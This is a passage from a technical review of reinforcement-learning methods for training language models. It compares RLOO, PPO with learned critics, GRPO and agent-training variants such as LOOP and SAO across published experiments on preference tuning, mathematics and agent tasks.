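The last 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8 points came with the move to four responses per prompt. This move improves the baseline, but in these experiments it also puts four times as many responses into each update. By the variance formula from the section on group size, RLOO with k = 4 has about a third of the sampling noise of a method that draws one response per prompt, even if that method knows the prompt's expected reward exactly. The study includes no run of REINFORCE or PPO with four times as many prompts per update,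 which would have matched the number of responses.

The runs with k = 2 allow a fairer comparison of noise. Averaging two responses halves the noise, but the rough baseline doubles it, so RLOO with k = 2 is about as noisy as one response with an exact baseline for the prompt. This setup beat the critic at λ = 1 by 3.8, 11.2 and 9.9 points, which suggests that the critic was far from exact or that something else in its training went wrong.

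On HH with the Pythia model, k = 2 also beat k = 4, by 3.9 points. The theory gives no reason for a smaller group to do better when it also means fewer responses, so this reversal gives an idea of how much the results vary from run to run.

One comparison in the study, between RLOO and RAFT, does match the number of responses. RAFT samples k responses and trains only on the one with the highest reward. RLOO beat it on every task, with an average win rate of 61.9% against 59.5% for k = 4, and 61.3% against 56.1% for k = 2. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RLOO's performance also fell less than RAFT's. This is to be expected, since the response with the highest noisy reward is often just the one whose reward the noise raised most.

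### PPO's very short answers

The widest gap, on HH with the Llama model, goes together with a large difference in length. Here are the average lengths beside the win rates:

| Method | Average length in tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | 47.2 | 55.3% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 58.6 | 62.2% |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 60.6 | 64.1% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns. When a user asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO policy answered in one sentence that named soreness and injury. The RLOO policy (k = 4) wrote the same sentence, then explained the cause and how to avoid it. A judge picking the more helpful answer will prefer the RLOO answer, so much of the 32-point gap may come from PPO having learned to stop early.

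GPT-4's bias toward longer answers can't be the whole explanation, because PPO's policy also scored lower than the others on the reward model, whose score PPO was trained to maximize. The shortening resembles the collapse that Yuan and colleagues later traced to a critic whose predictions rose as a response looked more complete. That mechanism requires λ below 1, and here too, setting λ = 1 while keeping the critic more than doubled the length of the answers.

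Answers of 60 tokens also favour RLOO because they contain few separate steps to credit, so even a good critic could add little. We can't infer from Ahmadian and colleagues' results how well RLOO works on responses of thousands of tokens.

### Replications with a carefully tuned PPO

PPO has many details that are easy to get wrong. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) listed more than 20 in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* while reproducing OpenAI's early work on TL;DR. Their PPO improved larger Pythia models more than smaller ones, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released.

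Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) then tested RLOO with the same starting models and reward models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO at k = 2 won 78.7% of comparisons against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4. Ahmadian and colleagues had reported 74.2% at the same k and model size. Hugging Face describes RLOO's win rate as competitive with PPO's, which is a much weaker claim than a ten-point lead.

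A table in *REBEL* (2024), a paper on another training method, supports the same conclusion. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, it lists PPO at 77.6% and RLOO with k = 4 at 77.9%. The RLOO figure comes from Ahmadian and colleagues, who reported 67.6% for PPO. The table marks its PPO and RLOO figures as coming from different sources, so they probably come from separate experiments with different reward models. Even so, the 77.6% result shows that PPO can exceed 67.6% on this task.

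RLOO's clearer advantage in Hugging Face's replication was in computation. It used 50% to 70% less GPU memory than PPO and trained two to three times as fast. Some of the memory saving must come from the software, because removing the critic from a set of four equally large models saves only about 44%. That estimate assumes 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one, and it excludes activations.

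The replication also had an implementation problem that substantially changed its RLOO estimator. Its code used PPO's clipped loss with one probability ratio for the whole response. This ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update, but the software computed slightly different probabilities during generation and training because it stored numbers in bf16, a low-precision 16-bit format. These small errors multiply over the tokens of a response. In one short example, the ratio for the whole response was about 12, while the token ratios printed for the same kind of data were between 0.94 and 1.09. Clipping then removed the gradient for 20% to 40% of the batch, compared with about 3% under PPO's token-by-token ratios. RLOO as Ahmadian and colleagues define it has no ratio and no clipping, so it would not have lost any gradient this way.

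### A larger sweep of preference-tuning methods

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, considered Ahmadian and colleagues' search over settings too limited. They gave every algorithm the same compute budget and tried three values each for three of its settings, in more than 3,500 training runs altogether. All runs started from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. A seven-billion-parameter model judged the best run of each method against the starting model:

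| Method | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |

PPO again did worse than the simpler methods, but the sweep doesn't rule out that better tuning would help it. The sweep varied PPO's learning rate, KL penalty strength and sampling temperature, but not λ, whose value the paper doesn't report. REINFORCE without any baseline beat PPO on both tasks, which suggests that PPO's critic wasn't working well. GRPO also had the advantage of 10 or more responses per prompt. The comparison didn't include RLOO, although GRPO's results here are a rough guide to how it would perform.

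The win rates are noisy too. Each comes from 200 prompts, so the difference between two methods has a standard error of about five points, which makes GRPO's lead over PPO clear on TL;DR but doubtful on HH. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a policy that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO's 75% therefore reflects either luck or a bias in the judge toward something other than quality.

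### DeepSeek's test of two values of λ

In mathematics a program checks the answers, so errors by a judge or reward model can't distort the comparison. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek tested λ directly by training DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion used per token) on the MATH competition problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close to it with λ = 1.

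Changing λ alone, without a new critic, starting model or loss, removed most of the gap. This is strong evidence that the choice of λ contributed to at least some of PPO's worse results, but weaker evidence about the small gap that remained. The supplement shows the results only as curves and doesn't report the number of responses per prompt or the compute each method used.

The KL penalty differed as well. PPO, as DeepSeek describes it, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses accumulate a larger penalty. In GRPO, the penalty is a separate term in the loss. DeepSeek suggests that PPO's per-token penalty may keep responses from growing longer, and this alone could reduce accuracy somewhat on hard problems.

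DeepSeek also argues that critics may work poorly in long reasoning because a policy that reflects on its work may later contradict what it wrote earlier, making a partial response a poor guide to the final reward. This makes the value function harder to learn, but the value of a partial response already averages over everything the policy may still write, including corrections. If the policy usually corrects its mistakes, a mistake should lower the value only a little.

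DeepSeek chose GRPO for R1 for practical reasons. PPO could reach comparable performance, but only if λ was tuned and a second large network was kept in memory.

### PPO runs at λ = 1

*Open-Reasoner-Zero*, described in the section on critics, trained steadily with PPO at λ = 1, but this doesn't show that the critic was worth having. The project sampled 64 responses per prompt, so RLOO could have run on the same data without a second network, using the average reward of the other 63 as each response's baseline. At a success rate of 50%, that baseline would have had a standard error of only about 0.06.

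The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a direct comparison from Logic-RL, a project that trained models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who is lying. PPO at λ = 1 significantly outperformed both GRPO and REINFORCE++ in accuracy and reward, and REINFORCE++ beat GRPO on nearly every measure. Neither GRPO nor REINFORCE++ has a critic, so something else in GRPO, such as its two divisions, may have contributed to its last place. The survey warns that training used only this type of puzzle, so the ranking may not hold for mathematics or programming.

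### Comparisons on an arithmetic game

Two small studies used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the game alone and then tested it on other benchmarks. Besides GSM8K and MATH, these included BBH and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning and knowledge more broadly. Accuracy in percent was:

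| Benchmark | No training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO, without replacing uniform groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

PPO and GRPO are nearly tied. Their half-point difference on GSM8K is too small to be meaningful with about 1,300 test problems, and PPO is slightly ahead on MATH. The gap between GRPO and DAPO on GSM8K is five times as large, although both compute their baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. These two methods differ in how they average the loss over tokens, where they set the clipping limits, and whether they apply a KL penalty. On this evidence, such choices matter at least as much as having a critic.

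We can't conclude more from the study because Lian doesn't report PPO's λ or any repeated runs. The gains from training were also small, since the test problems had little in common with the game. The tests of group size are more informative. For GRPO, four responses per prompt clearly beat two, while eight were only marginally better than four. This fits the earlier calculation that a more accurate baseline helps mainly in the smallest groups.

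The other study, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), measured performance on the game itself. It trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for 250 steps with each method. The reward, weighted 90% for accuracy and 10% for correct formatting, reached 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO. If the whole difference came from accuracy, accuracy would differ by less than one percentage point.

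*AgentArk* (2026) found a similar tie, but its reward was not sparse because a separate model judged the reasoning process. In eight comparisons on grade-school mathematics and medical questions, PPO was ahead six times, and the two methods never differed by more than 0.7 points. The paper attributes PPO's slight lead to the lower variance of its learned baseline, but the gaps are too small to support any explanation.

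### RLOO itself on mathematics

All the mathematics comparisons above used GRPO or a variant of it. GRPO's advantages differ little from RLOO's when rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are small, but its division by response length can change what the policy learns (see the section on GRPO). If PPO and GRPO tie, then PPO and RLOO would probably tie too, but a direct comparison would be needed to establish that.

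Kazemnejad and colleagues ran RLOO and PPO at λ = 1, but mainly to compare them with VinePPO, which beat both. In Hu and colleagues' test with competition problems and Python, the group-mean version of REINFORCE++ beat PPO by about two points. Its advantages match RLOO's except in scale. The test covered only five small competitions, so the lead is at most suggestive.

### What agrees once λ is set properly

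Ahmadian and colleagues, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and DeepSeek each compared λ = 0.95 with λ = 1 and found λ = 1 better. The models' responses ranged from a few dozen tokens to long chains of reasoning, and rewards came from a reward model in one case and from checked answers in the others. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite, but only after pretraining the critic and training it on final rewards. A λ below 1 can help with a critic of that quality but is risky without one.

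At λ = 1, the large gaps between PPO and group baselines mostly disappear. PPO came close to GRPO in DeepSeek's test and beat it on logic puzzles. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it trailed GRPO on the AIME by the equivalent of about two problems out of 30. The main exception is in preference tuning, where RLOO with k = 4 beat the critic at λ = 1 by 7 to 12 points, though RLOO had four times as many responses.

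Theory also predicts near-ties. At λ = 1 neither baseline biases the gradient, so the two methods differ mainly in noise. With the same total number of responses, even an exact baseline for each prompt would remove only a quarter of the sampling noise of RLOO with k = 4, and a real critic is less accurate than an exact baseline.

A critic can gain more than this only by tracking how the expected reward changes within a response. VAPO used a pretrained critic and a λ below 1 and beat the group-based DAPO, which suggests that a critic can do better than it does in PPO at λ = 1.

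## Batch size, long agent tasks and asynchronous training

Most of the comparisons so far used a single batch size, the number of responses that go into one policy update. A larger batch averages out noise but can't remove bias. A critic with λ below 1 accepts some bias to reduce noise, so it should do well with small batches but worse relative to a group baseline as batches grow. In long agent tasks, a model takes dozens of steps with tools, so large batches require a lot of compute, which gives engineers a reason to reconsider critics.

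### How the ranking changes with batch size

Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy update rule and differed only in how they computed advantages. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,096 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to complete command-line tasks using up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO sampled one response per prompt, and GRPO sampled up to 16.

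PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive λ, where a higher α means less reliance on the critic. Average test scores, in percent, were:

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
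| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, PPO outperformed GRPO with small batches. With 1,024 or more responses per update, GRPO beat the version of PPO that relied most on its critic and tied with the other two. In terminal tasks, PPO led by three to six points at the two smaller batch sizes and tied with GRPO at 2,048.

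Part of GRPO's weakness in the smallest mathematics batches comes from its group size. A batch of four held two groups of two, and a baseline taken from one other response doubles the variance. Small groups can't explain the terminal results, where every group had 16 responses. But those scores come from one training run per setting, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

All the language-model runs used GRPO with its division by the standard deviation, so none of them directly tested the leave-one-out baseline. With 16 responses and rewards of 0 or 1, the division changes the relative weights of groups containing both rewards by at most a factor of about two. It could matter more in the terminal tasks, where partial scores are possible on the hidden tests.

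The study's other experiments come closer to RLOO. They trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) move forward. Here the main group method subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and every update had the same length. Since this baseline differs from leave-one-out only in scale, the updates were the same as RLOO's. The table gives the batch size from which the group baseline led or tied with PPO:

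| Task | Actions per episode | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | Led from 4 | Led from 4 | Led from 4 |
| | 25 | Led from 256 | Led from 1,024 | Led from 1,024 |
| | 200 | Led at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | Led from 16 | Led from 16 | Led from 16 |
| | 25 | Led from 4,096 | Tied at 16,384 | PPO kept its lead |
| | 200 | Tied from 256 | PPO kept its lead | PPO kept its lead |

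The group baseline generally took longer to catch up with PPO when episodes were longer. PPO also stayed ahead longer when it relied less on the critic's later predictions.

### Why a larger batch favours the group baseline

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely a batch's gradient points along the true gradient. They describe each method with two numbers. The *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, so it is 1 when the average points in exactly the right direction. The *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one response divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is about

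$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}} .$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$, but the result can never exceed $c$. Suppose a group baseline has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$, while a critic has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. The expected cosines are then:

| Responses per update | Group baseline | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The two methods cross at about 4,300 responses. RLOO always has $c=1$ on fresh responses because its gradient is unbiased.

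To check the formula, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient in the control tasks from about two million episodes. In HalfCheetah, the formula's predictions were typically within 0.003 of the measured cosines. PPO's alignment was always lower than the group baseline's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. The group baseline's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. The paper also proves that the variance of the plain REINFORCE gradient grows at most in proportion to the number of actions when the total reward is bounded.

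However, the trade of bias for noise can't fully explain the critic's benefit. With λ = 1 a critic adds no bias, yet PPO's control scores at λ = 1 were within 0.004 of those at α = 1.5 at every batch size. Most of the benefit there probably came from using the critic as a baseline that changes during the episode.

The final score was also unusually easy for the critic to predict in these tasks. The environment computed a reward at every step and gave the total at the end, and the critic's input included the reward accumulated so far. Halfway through an episode, that running total was already roughly half of the final score. Language model tasks graded pass or fail have no running total, so the control results may overstate how much a critic helps on long responses.

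The language-model runs give weaker evidence that longer tasks favour critics. PPO with α = 0.5 lost its lead between 256 and 1,024 responses in mathematics and between 512 and 2,048 in the terminal tasks, and these ranges overlap. With α = 1.5, the ranges are 64 to 256 and 512 to 2,048, which do not overlap. But the mathematics and terminal runs differed in model and kind of task as well as length.

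### LOOP: leave-one-out advantages with PPO's clipping

When responses take a lot of compute to generate, engineers also want to use each one for more than one update. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LOOP. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and every token in an attempt receives that attempt's leave-one-out advantage. LOOP then takes several update steps on the same attempts, using PPO's token-by-token probability ratios and clipping, but no critic. LOOP is identical to RLOO when it takes only one step on each fresh batch.

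They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. Automated tests check the result at the end of each attempt, and the reward during training is the share of tests passed. Averaged over three runs, the share of test tasks solved was:

| Method | Baseline | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 51% |
| RLOO | Leave-one-out | 57% |
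| GRPO | Group mean | 58% |
| LOOP | Leave-one-out | 71% |

PPO and LOOP both use clipping, so the 20-point gap between them is evidence against the critic in this experiment. But that critic was only a small value head, whereas Wei and colleagues pretrained and trained a critic with the policy's full architecture. LOOP and RLOO have the same baseline, so the 14 points between them come from reusing attempts and clipping the objective. Those two changes made a bigger difference than replacing PPO with RLOO.

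### Waiting for the slowest response

Agent attempts vary widely in length. *Synchronous* training collects a whole batch before updating the policy, so much of the hardware sits idle while the last attempts finish. *Asynchronous* training avoids this by updating the policy on finished attempts while other machines keep generating.

A group baseline brings back some of the waiting, because no response in a group has an advantage until all of them have rewards. Suppose 90% of attempts take 10 minutes and 10% take an hour. A single attempt then takes 15 minutes on average, but a group of eight has a 57% chance of including at least one slow attempt and takes 38 minutes on average to complete. A quick attempt in a group with a slow one waits an extra 50 minutes, so if the trainer updates the policy every five minutes, the attempt is ten updates older when it is used for training.

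LOOP shortens the wait by ending collection before the slowest responses finish. Leaving these responses out biases the gradient if length is related to success (see the section on the leave-one-out baseline).

With one response per prompt, training can use each response as soon as it is complete, so a slow response no longer delays the others. A slow response is still partly out of date, since the policy may have changed several times while the model was writing it. This approach needs a baseline that doesn't come from sibling responses.

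### SAO: one response per prompt with a critic

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SAO, a method that uses a critic, samples one response per prompt and trains on each response when it finishes. Three changes to PPO make this training stable.

The first is a stricter rule for out-of-date tokens. SAO divides each token's current probability by the probability recorded when the model generated it. It does not recompute probabilities under an old policy, because several versions of the model may have contributed to one response. If the ratio falls outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs, the token contributes nothing to the update. For example, if a token in a successful response is now half as likely as when the model wrote it, PPO would still raise its probability, but SAO discards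 it. This loses some useful corrections and biases the gradient, but it removes the tokens for which the old data are least reliable.

The second change is to the critic's training. Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic, then update it twice for every policy update so that it keeps up with the policy. They train it on final rewards and set α = 1.5 for the policy. They also freeze the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, because these layers produced very large gradients.

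The third is a version of GAE that skips tool outputs. An agent's response alternates between text the policy wrote and text a tool returned. SAO compares the critic's prediction at the last token of one action with its prediction at the first token of the next, and ignores the predictions in between. If a tool reports that a program has crashed, the resulting drop in value counts towards the action that ran the program. At λ = 1, including the skipped predictions would give the same advantage estimate. With λ below 1, skipping them also prevents a long tool output from reducing how much later results count towards an earlier action.

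### What SAO achieved

The mathematics tests used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could run Python, first fine-tuned on examples of tool use. For software repair, the same model without this fine-tuning learned to fix real bugs in up to 300 turns. Accuracy in percent was:

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
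| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO with SAO's token rule | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO with the token rule only | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 | – |
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

Unmodified GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps, and its scores are the last before the collapse. With SAO's token rule, GRPO trained stably and gained 9.3 points on the AIME. So on that benchmark, handling out-of-date tokens made more difference than replacing the group with a critic.

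Full SAO beat GRPO with the same token rule by 3.8 points on the AIME and by 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Without its other additions, SAO was only 0.7 points ahead on the AIME, so most of its lead depended on how Hou and colleagues trained the critic. The two methods performed about equally until roughly step 400, when their scores diverged.

The lead is consistent across all five benchmarks but modest on each. On the AIME, the 3.8-point lead is about one problem out of 30, averaged over 16 evaluations. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the 2.8-point lead is only about one standard error if the two evaluations are independent. The paper gives no figures for variation between training runs.

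The ablations suggest that this variation could be large:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Critic's attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Unmodified VAPO | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Training the critic's attention layers lowered the AIME score by 6.7 points but the BeyondAIME score by only 0.3, although both benchmarks consist of competition mathematics. VAPO's result is also hard to interpret. Its training collapsed after about 90 steps, yet it scored 91.3% on the AIME, higher than SAO's 89.8% after 400 steps in a separate test.

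In the same test, Hou and colleagues tried giving each turn a single advantage instead of one per token. This lowered AIME accuracy after 400 steps to 85.8% or 87.3%, depending on how they computed a turn's value. By contrast, Li, Zhou and colleagues found in *Turn-PPO* that treating each turn as one action made PPO more stable on other agent tasks. They also found ordinary PPO more robust than GRPO.

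SAO was later used in training GLM-5.2, an open model that has 750 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token. Training with a critic and one response per prompt is therefore practical at large scale, but Hou and colleagues report no comparison with a group baseline on that model.

### Other explanations for SAO's lead

SAO and GRPO both used 128 responses per update, but SAO drew them from 128 prompts and GRPO from 16 prompts with eight responses each. Differences between prompts therefore added eight times as much variance to GRPO's gradient as to SAO's. *Turn-PPO* likewise reports, in its closing practical advice, that PPO does better with more varied prompts in a batch, while GRPO does better with more responses per prompt.

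Variety alone can't explain the result, because the baseline that averaged a prompt's last eight rewards also needed only one response per prompt, and the model trained with it ended slightly below the starting model on the AIME. Some of those rewards came from much older versions of the policy. Single-stream Policy Optimization, which discounts old results as the policy changes, did much better in its own tests, so a stronger baseline of this kind might narrow the gap to SAO.

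The critic also received extra training. Hou and colleagues consider large-scale value pretraining essential, and they updated the critic twice per step. GRPO got no matching increase in responses or computation. However, their accuracy tables don't show the time SAO saves by not waiting for groups. A fair test of efficiency would plot accuracy against total computation and elapsed time, including pretraining.

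SAO's experiments used 128 responses per update, which is in the range where Wei and colleagues found PPO ahead of GRPO on terminal tasks. PPO's lead disappeared at 2,048 responses per update, and SAO's lead might too.

Some tasks allow only one response per prompt, which rules out a leave-one-out baseline. Hou and colleagues simulated a service that gets one reaction to each piece of writing and whose users change their preferred style twice. SAO recovered faster after each change and reached higher rewards than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards across all prompts.

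### Other agent studies

The strongest result for a critic over RLOO itself comes from text adventure games. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on TextWorld, where an agent completes quests by typing commands. The share of games completed was:

| Model and games | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, easier | 88% | 51% | – |
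| 1.5 billion, harder | 59% | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 7 billion, easier | About 98% | About 98% | 79% |
| 7 billion, harder | 72% | 47% | 36% |

PPO's lead was larger on harder tasks and smaller with the larger model, which fits the idea that a critic helps most when success is rare. RLOO also beat GRPO by 11 and 19 points with the larger model, so GRPO results on agent tasks may understate what a leave-one-out baseline can do.

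*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) also favours RLOO over GRPO, for agents that answer questions by searching and reading the web. GRPO trained on slightly out-of-date responses and RLOO only on fresh ones, with the other settings unchanged. RLOO performed better and learned to read more pages. Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, brought no clear gain. This suggests that RLOO did better because its data was fresh, though the evidence is a comparison of learning curves.

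A group method can also reach high scores on long tasks if it samples enough attempts per task. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld with GRPO, using 32 attempts per task and a reward only for complete success. In its leaderboard entry, the model solved 86.9% of the standard test tasks, compared with 72.6% for LOOP's 32-billion-parameter model. The newer starting model and a larger limit on turns at test time account for part of that difference, and the study did not include a critic.

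Pu and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, with one training run per change. Reducing the group from 32 attempts to 8 lowered the average success rate by 16.4 points. They attribute the drop to groups in which every attempt fails, but the smaller groups also cut the attempts per update from 2,880 to 720. Splitting each batch into two successive updates lowered success by 17.4 points, even though the second update used data only one step old.

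That last result seems to contradict LOOP, which gained from reusing attempts, but the experiments differ in ways that could matter. Pu and colleagues had only 90 training tasks and visited all of them at every step, and the split run made twice as many updates at the same learning rate. It may have suffered mainly because the policy moved too far, and only slightly because the data was a little older.

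When computation is limited, RLOO may produce only modest gains, even with fresh data. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on AppWorld using LOOP with one update per batch, which makes it RLOO. After at most about ten rounds with six attempts per task, the success rate rose from 6.6% to 12–16%. The models solved almost none of the hardest tasks.

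Group methods can also estimate the value of intermediate steps when different attempts pass through the same situation. In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) merge identical observations, such as the same web page, from all attempts at a task. An observation's value is the average outcome of every attempt that reached it, discounted for the remaining steps. An action receives its attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage, plus credit for moving the agent to a higher-value observation.

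The method beat GRPO by up to 14.4% on a shopping simulator and up to 22.2% on a household simulator, and it also outperformed PPO with a critic. Its step values depend on different attempts reaching the same observation. If only one attempt reaches an observation, the value is that attempt's own discounted outcome. In open-ended work such as software repair, two attempts may rarely produce the same observation after the first few steps.

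## Baselines that combine sibling rewards with a critic

A trainer that samples several responses per prompt can also train a critic on them, and so use both a leave-one-out baseline and a critic. The other responses to the same prompt, or *siblings*, show how hard the prompt is, and the critic estimates how the chance of success changes within a response. *Le Critique* tests two ways of using both. One gives the critic the siblings as input, and the other averages the leave-one-out baseline with the critic's prediction.

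### What a critic may know

Besides the prompt and the tokens so far, a critic may use extra information $z$ without biasing the gradient, provided that $z$ is independent of the next token once the prompt and the earlier tokens are fixed. With $h_t$ for the prompt and earlier tokens and $y_t$ for the next token, the condition is

$$z\perp y_t\mid h_t\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb E\big[b(h_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big]=0 .$$

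This is the argument for the leave-one-out baseline, applied to each token.

The siblings' rewards satisfy the condition because the policy samples the siblings separately, so the tokens in this response can't affect them. A reference answer also satisfies it. The response's own reward violates it because it depends on $y_t$. A critic given this reward as input could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. The condition also rules out the response's later tokens and any compiler or tool feedback on them.

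The leave-one-out baseline is therefore already a value estimate. It uses the siblings' rewards as its extra information, needs no training, and gives the same prediction at every token.

*Le Critique* justifies giving the critic extra information with an inequality: the best possible prediction from more information is at least as accurate as the best from less. For reference answers and siblings, the two are equally accurate, because the prompt already determines the reference answer and, for a fixed policy, the siblings are independent of how this response will end. The information can still help a real critic by making the prediction easier to compute. For example, a critic given the solved grid of a Sudoku can judge a move without solving the puzzle.

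### Results with extra information

*Le Critique* calls a critic with such information *privileged*. It compared the group mean, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of task. Reasoning Gym is a mixture of generated puzzles. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output or finds an input that produces a given output. In Sudoku, the model fills in one cell per turn, using up to 32,768 tokens in total. Both critics used λ = 1, so the extra information could change only the noise in the gradient. The paper's group-mean advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, so it equals RLOO's advantage times a constant.

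| Task | Group size | Seeds | Extra information | Ordinary critic | Privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | 2 | Correct answer | Levelled off early | Best |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | 2 | Correct answer | Beat the group mean | Best, by a small margin |
| CodeIO | 4 | 3 | Three siblings and their rewards | Slightly below the group mean | Best |
| Sudoku | 4 | 3 | Solved grid | Below the group mean | Best, with the largest gain over the ordinary critic |

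The CodeIO result is the most relevant to choosing between RLOO and a critic, because the privileged critic in that experiment used only information that is also available to RLOO. Its input included the siblings' full text, while RLOO uses only their rewards.

The paper measures the critics by their explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V$ the critic's prediction. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement on a constant, and a negative value means that subtracting the prediction adds variance. The privileged critic had the higher explained variance in all four settings. Its lead was smallest on Reasoning Gym with groups of eight and largest on Sudoku, which matches the differences in reward.

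Explained variance compares a critic with a constant baseline, which is much weaker than a leave-one-out baseline. Suppose half the prompts in a batch have a success rate of 90% and half have 10%. The rewards then have a variance of 0.25. A leave-one-out baseline with eight responses per prompt reduces this to 0.103, so its explained variance is 0.59. A critic with an explained variance of 0.5 on this batch would be a worse baseline than the siblings' average.

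The critic and group-mean runs used the same number of responses, but each critic run used two more eight-GPU machines (four instead of two on Reasoning Gym, five instead of three on CodeIO, and six instead of four on Sudoku). With the same hardware, the group-mean runs could have generated more responses. The comparison between the two critics is fairer because both used the same hardware. All these results are training rewards, not scores on separate test problems.

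### Showing the critic a right and a wrong response

Tests on competition mathematics give a clearer idea of which extra information helps. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, sampled eight responses per prompt and showed the critic one right and one wrong sibling, labelled as such, while it evaluated each response. If all the siblings had the same outcome, the critic saw two of them, plus the correct answer if all were wrong. Average accuracy on five competition benchmarks was:

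| Method | What the critic sees besides the response | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No critic | 45.2% | 48.3% |
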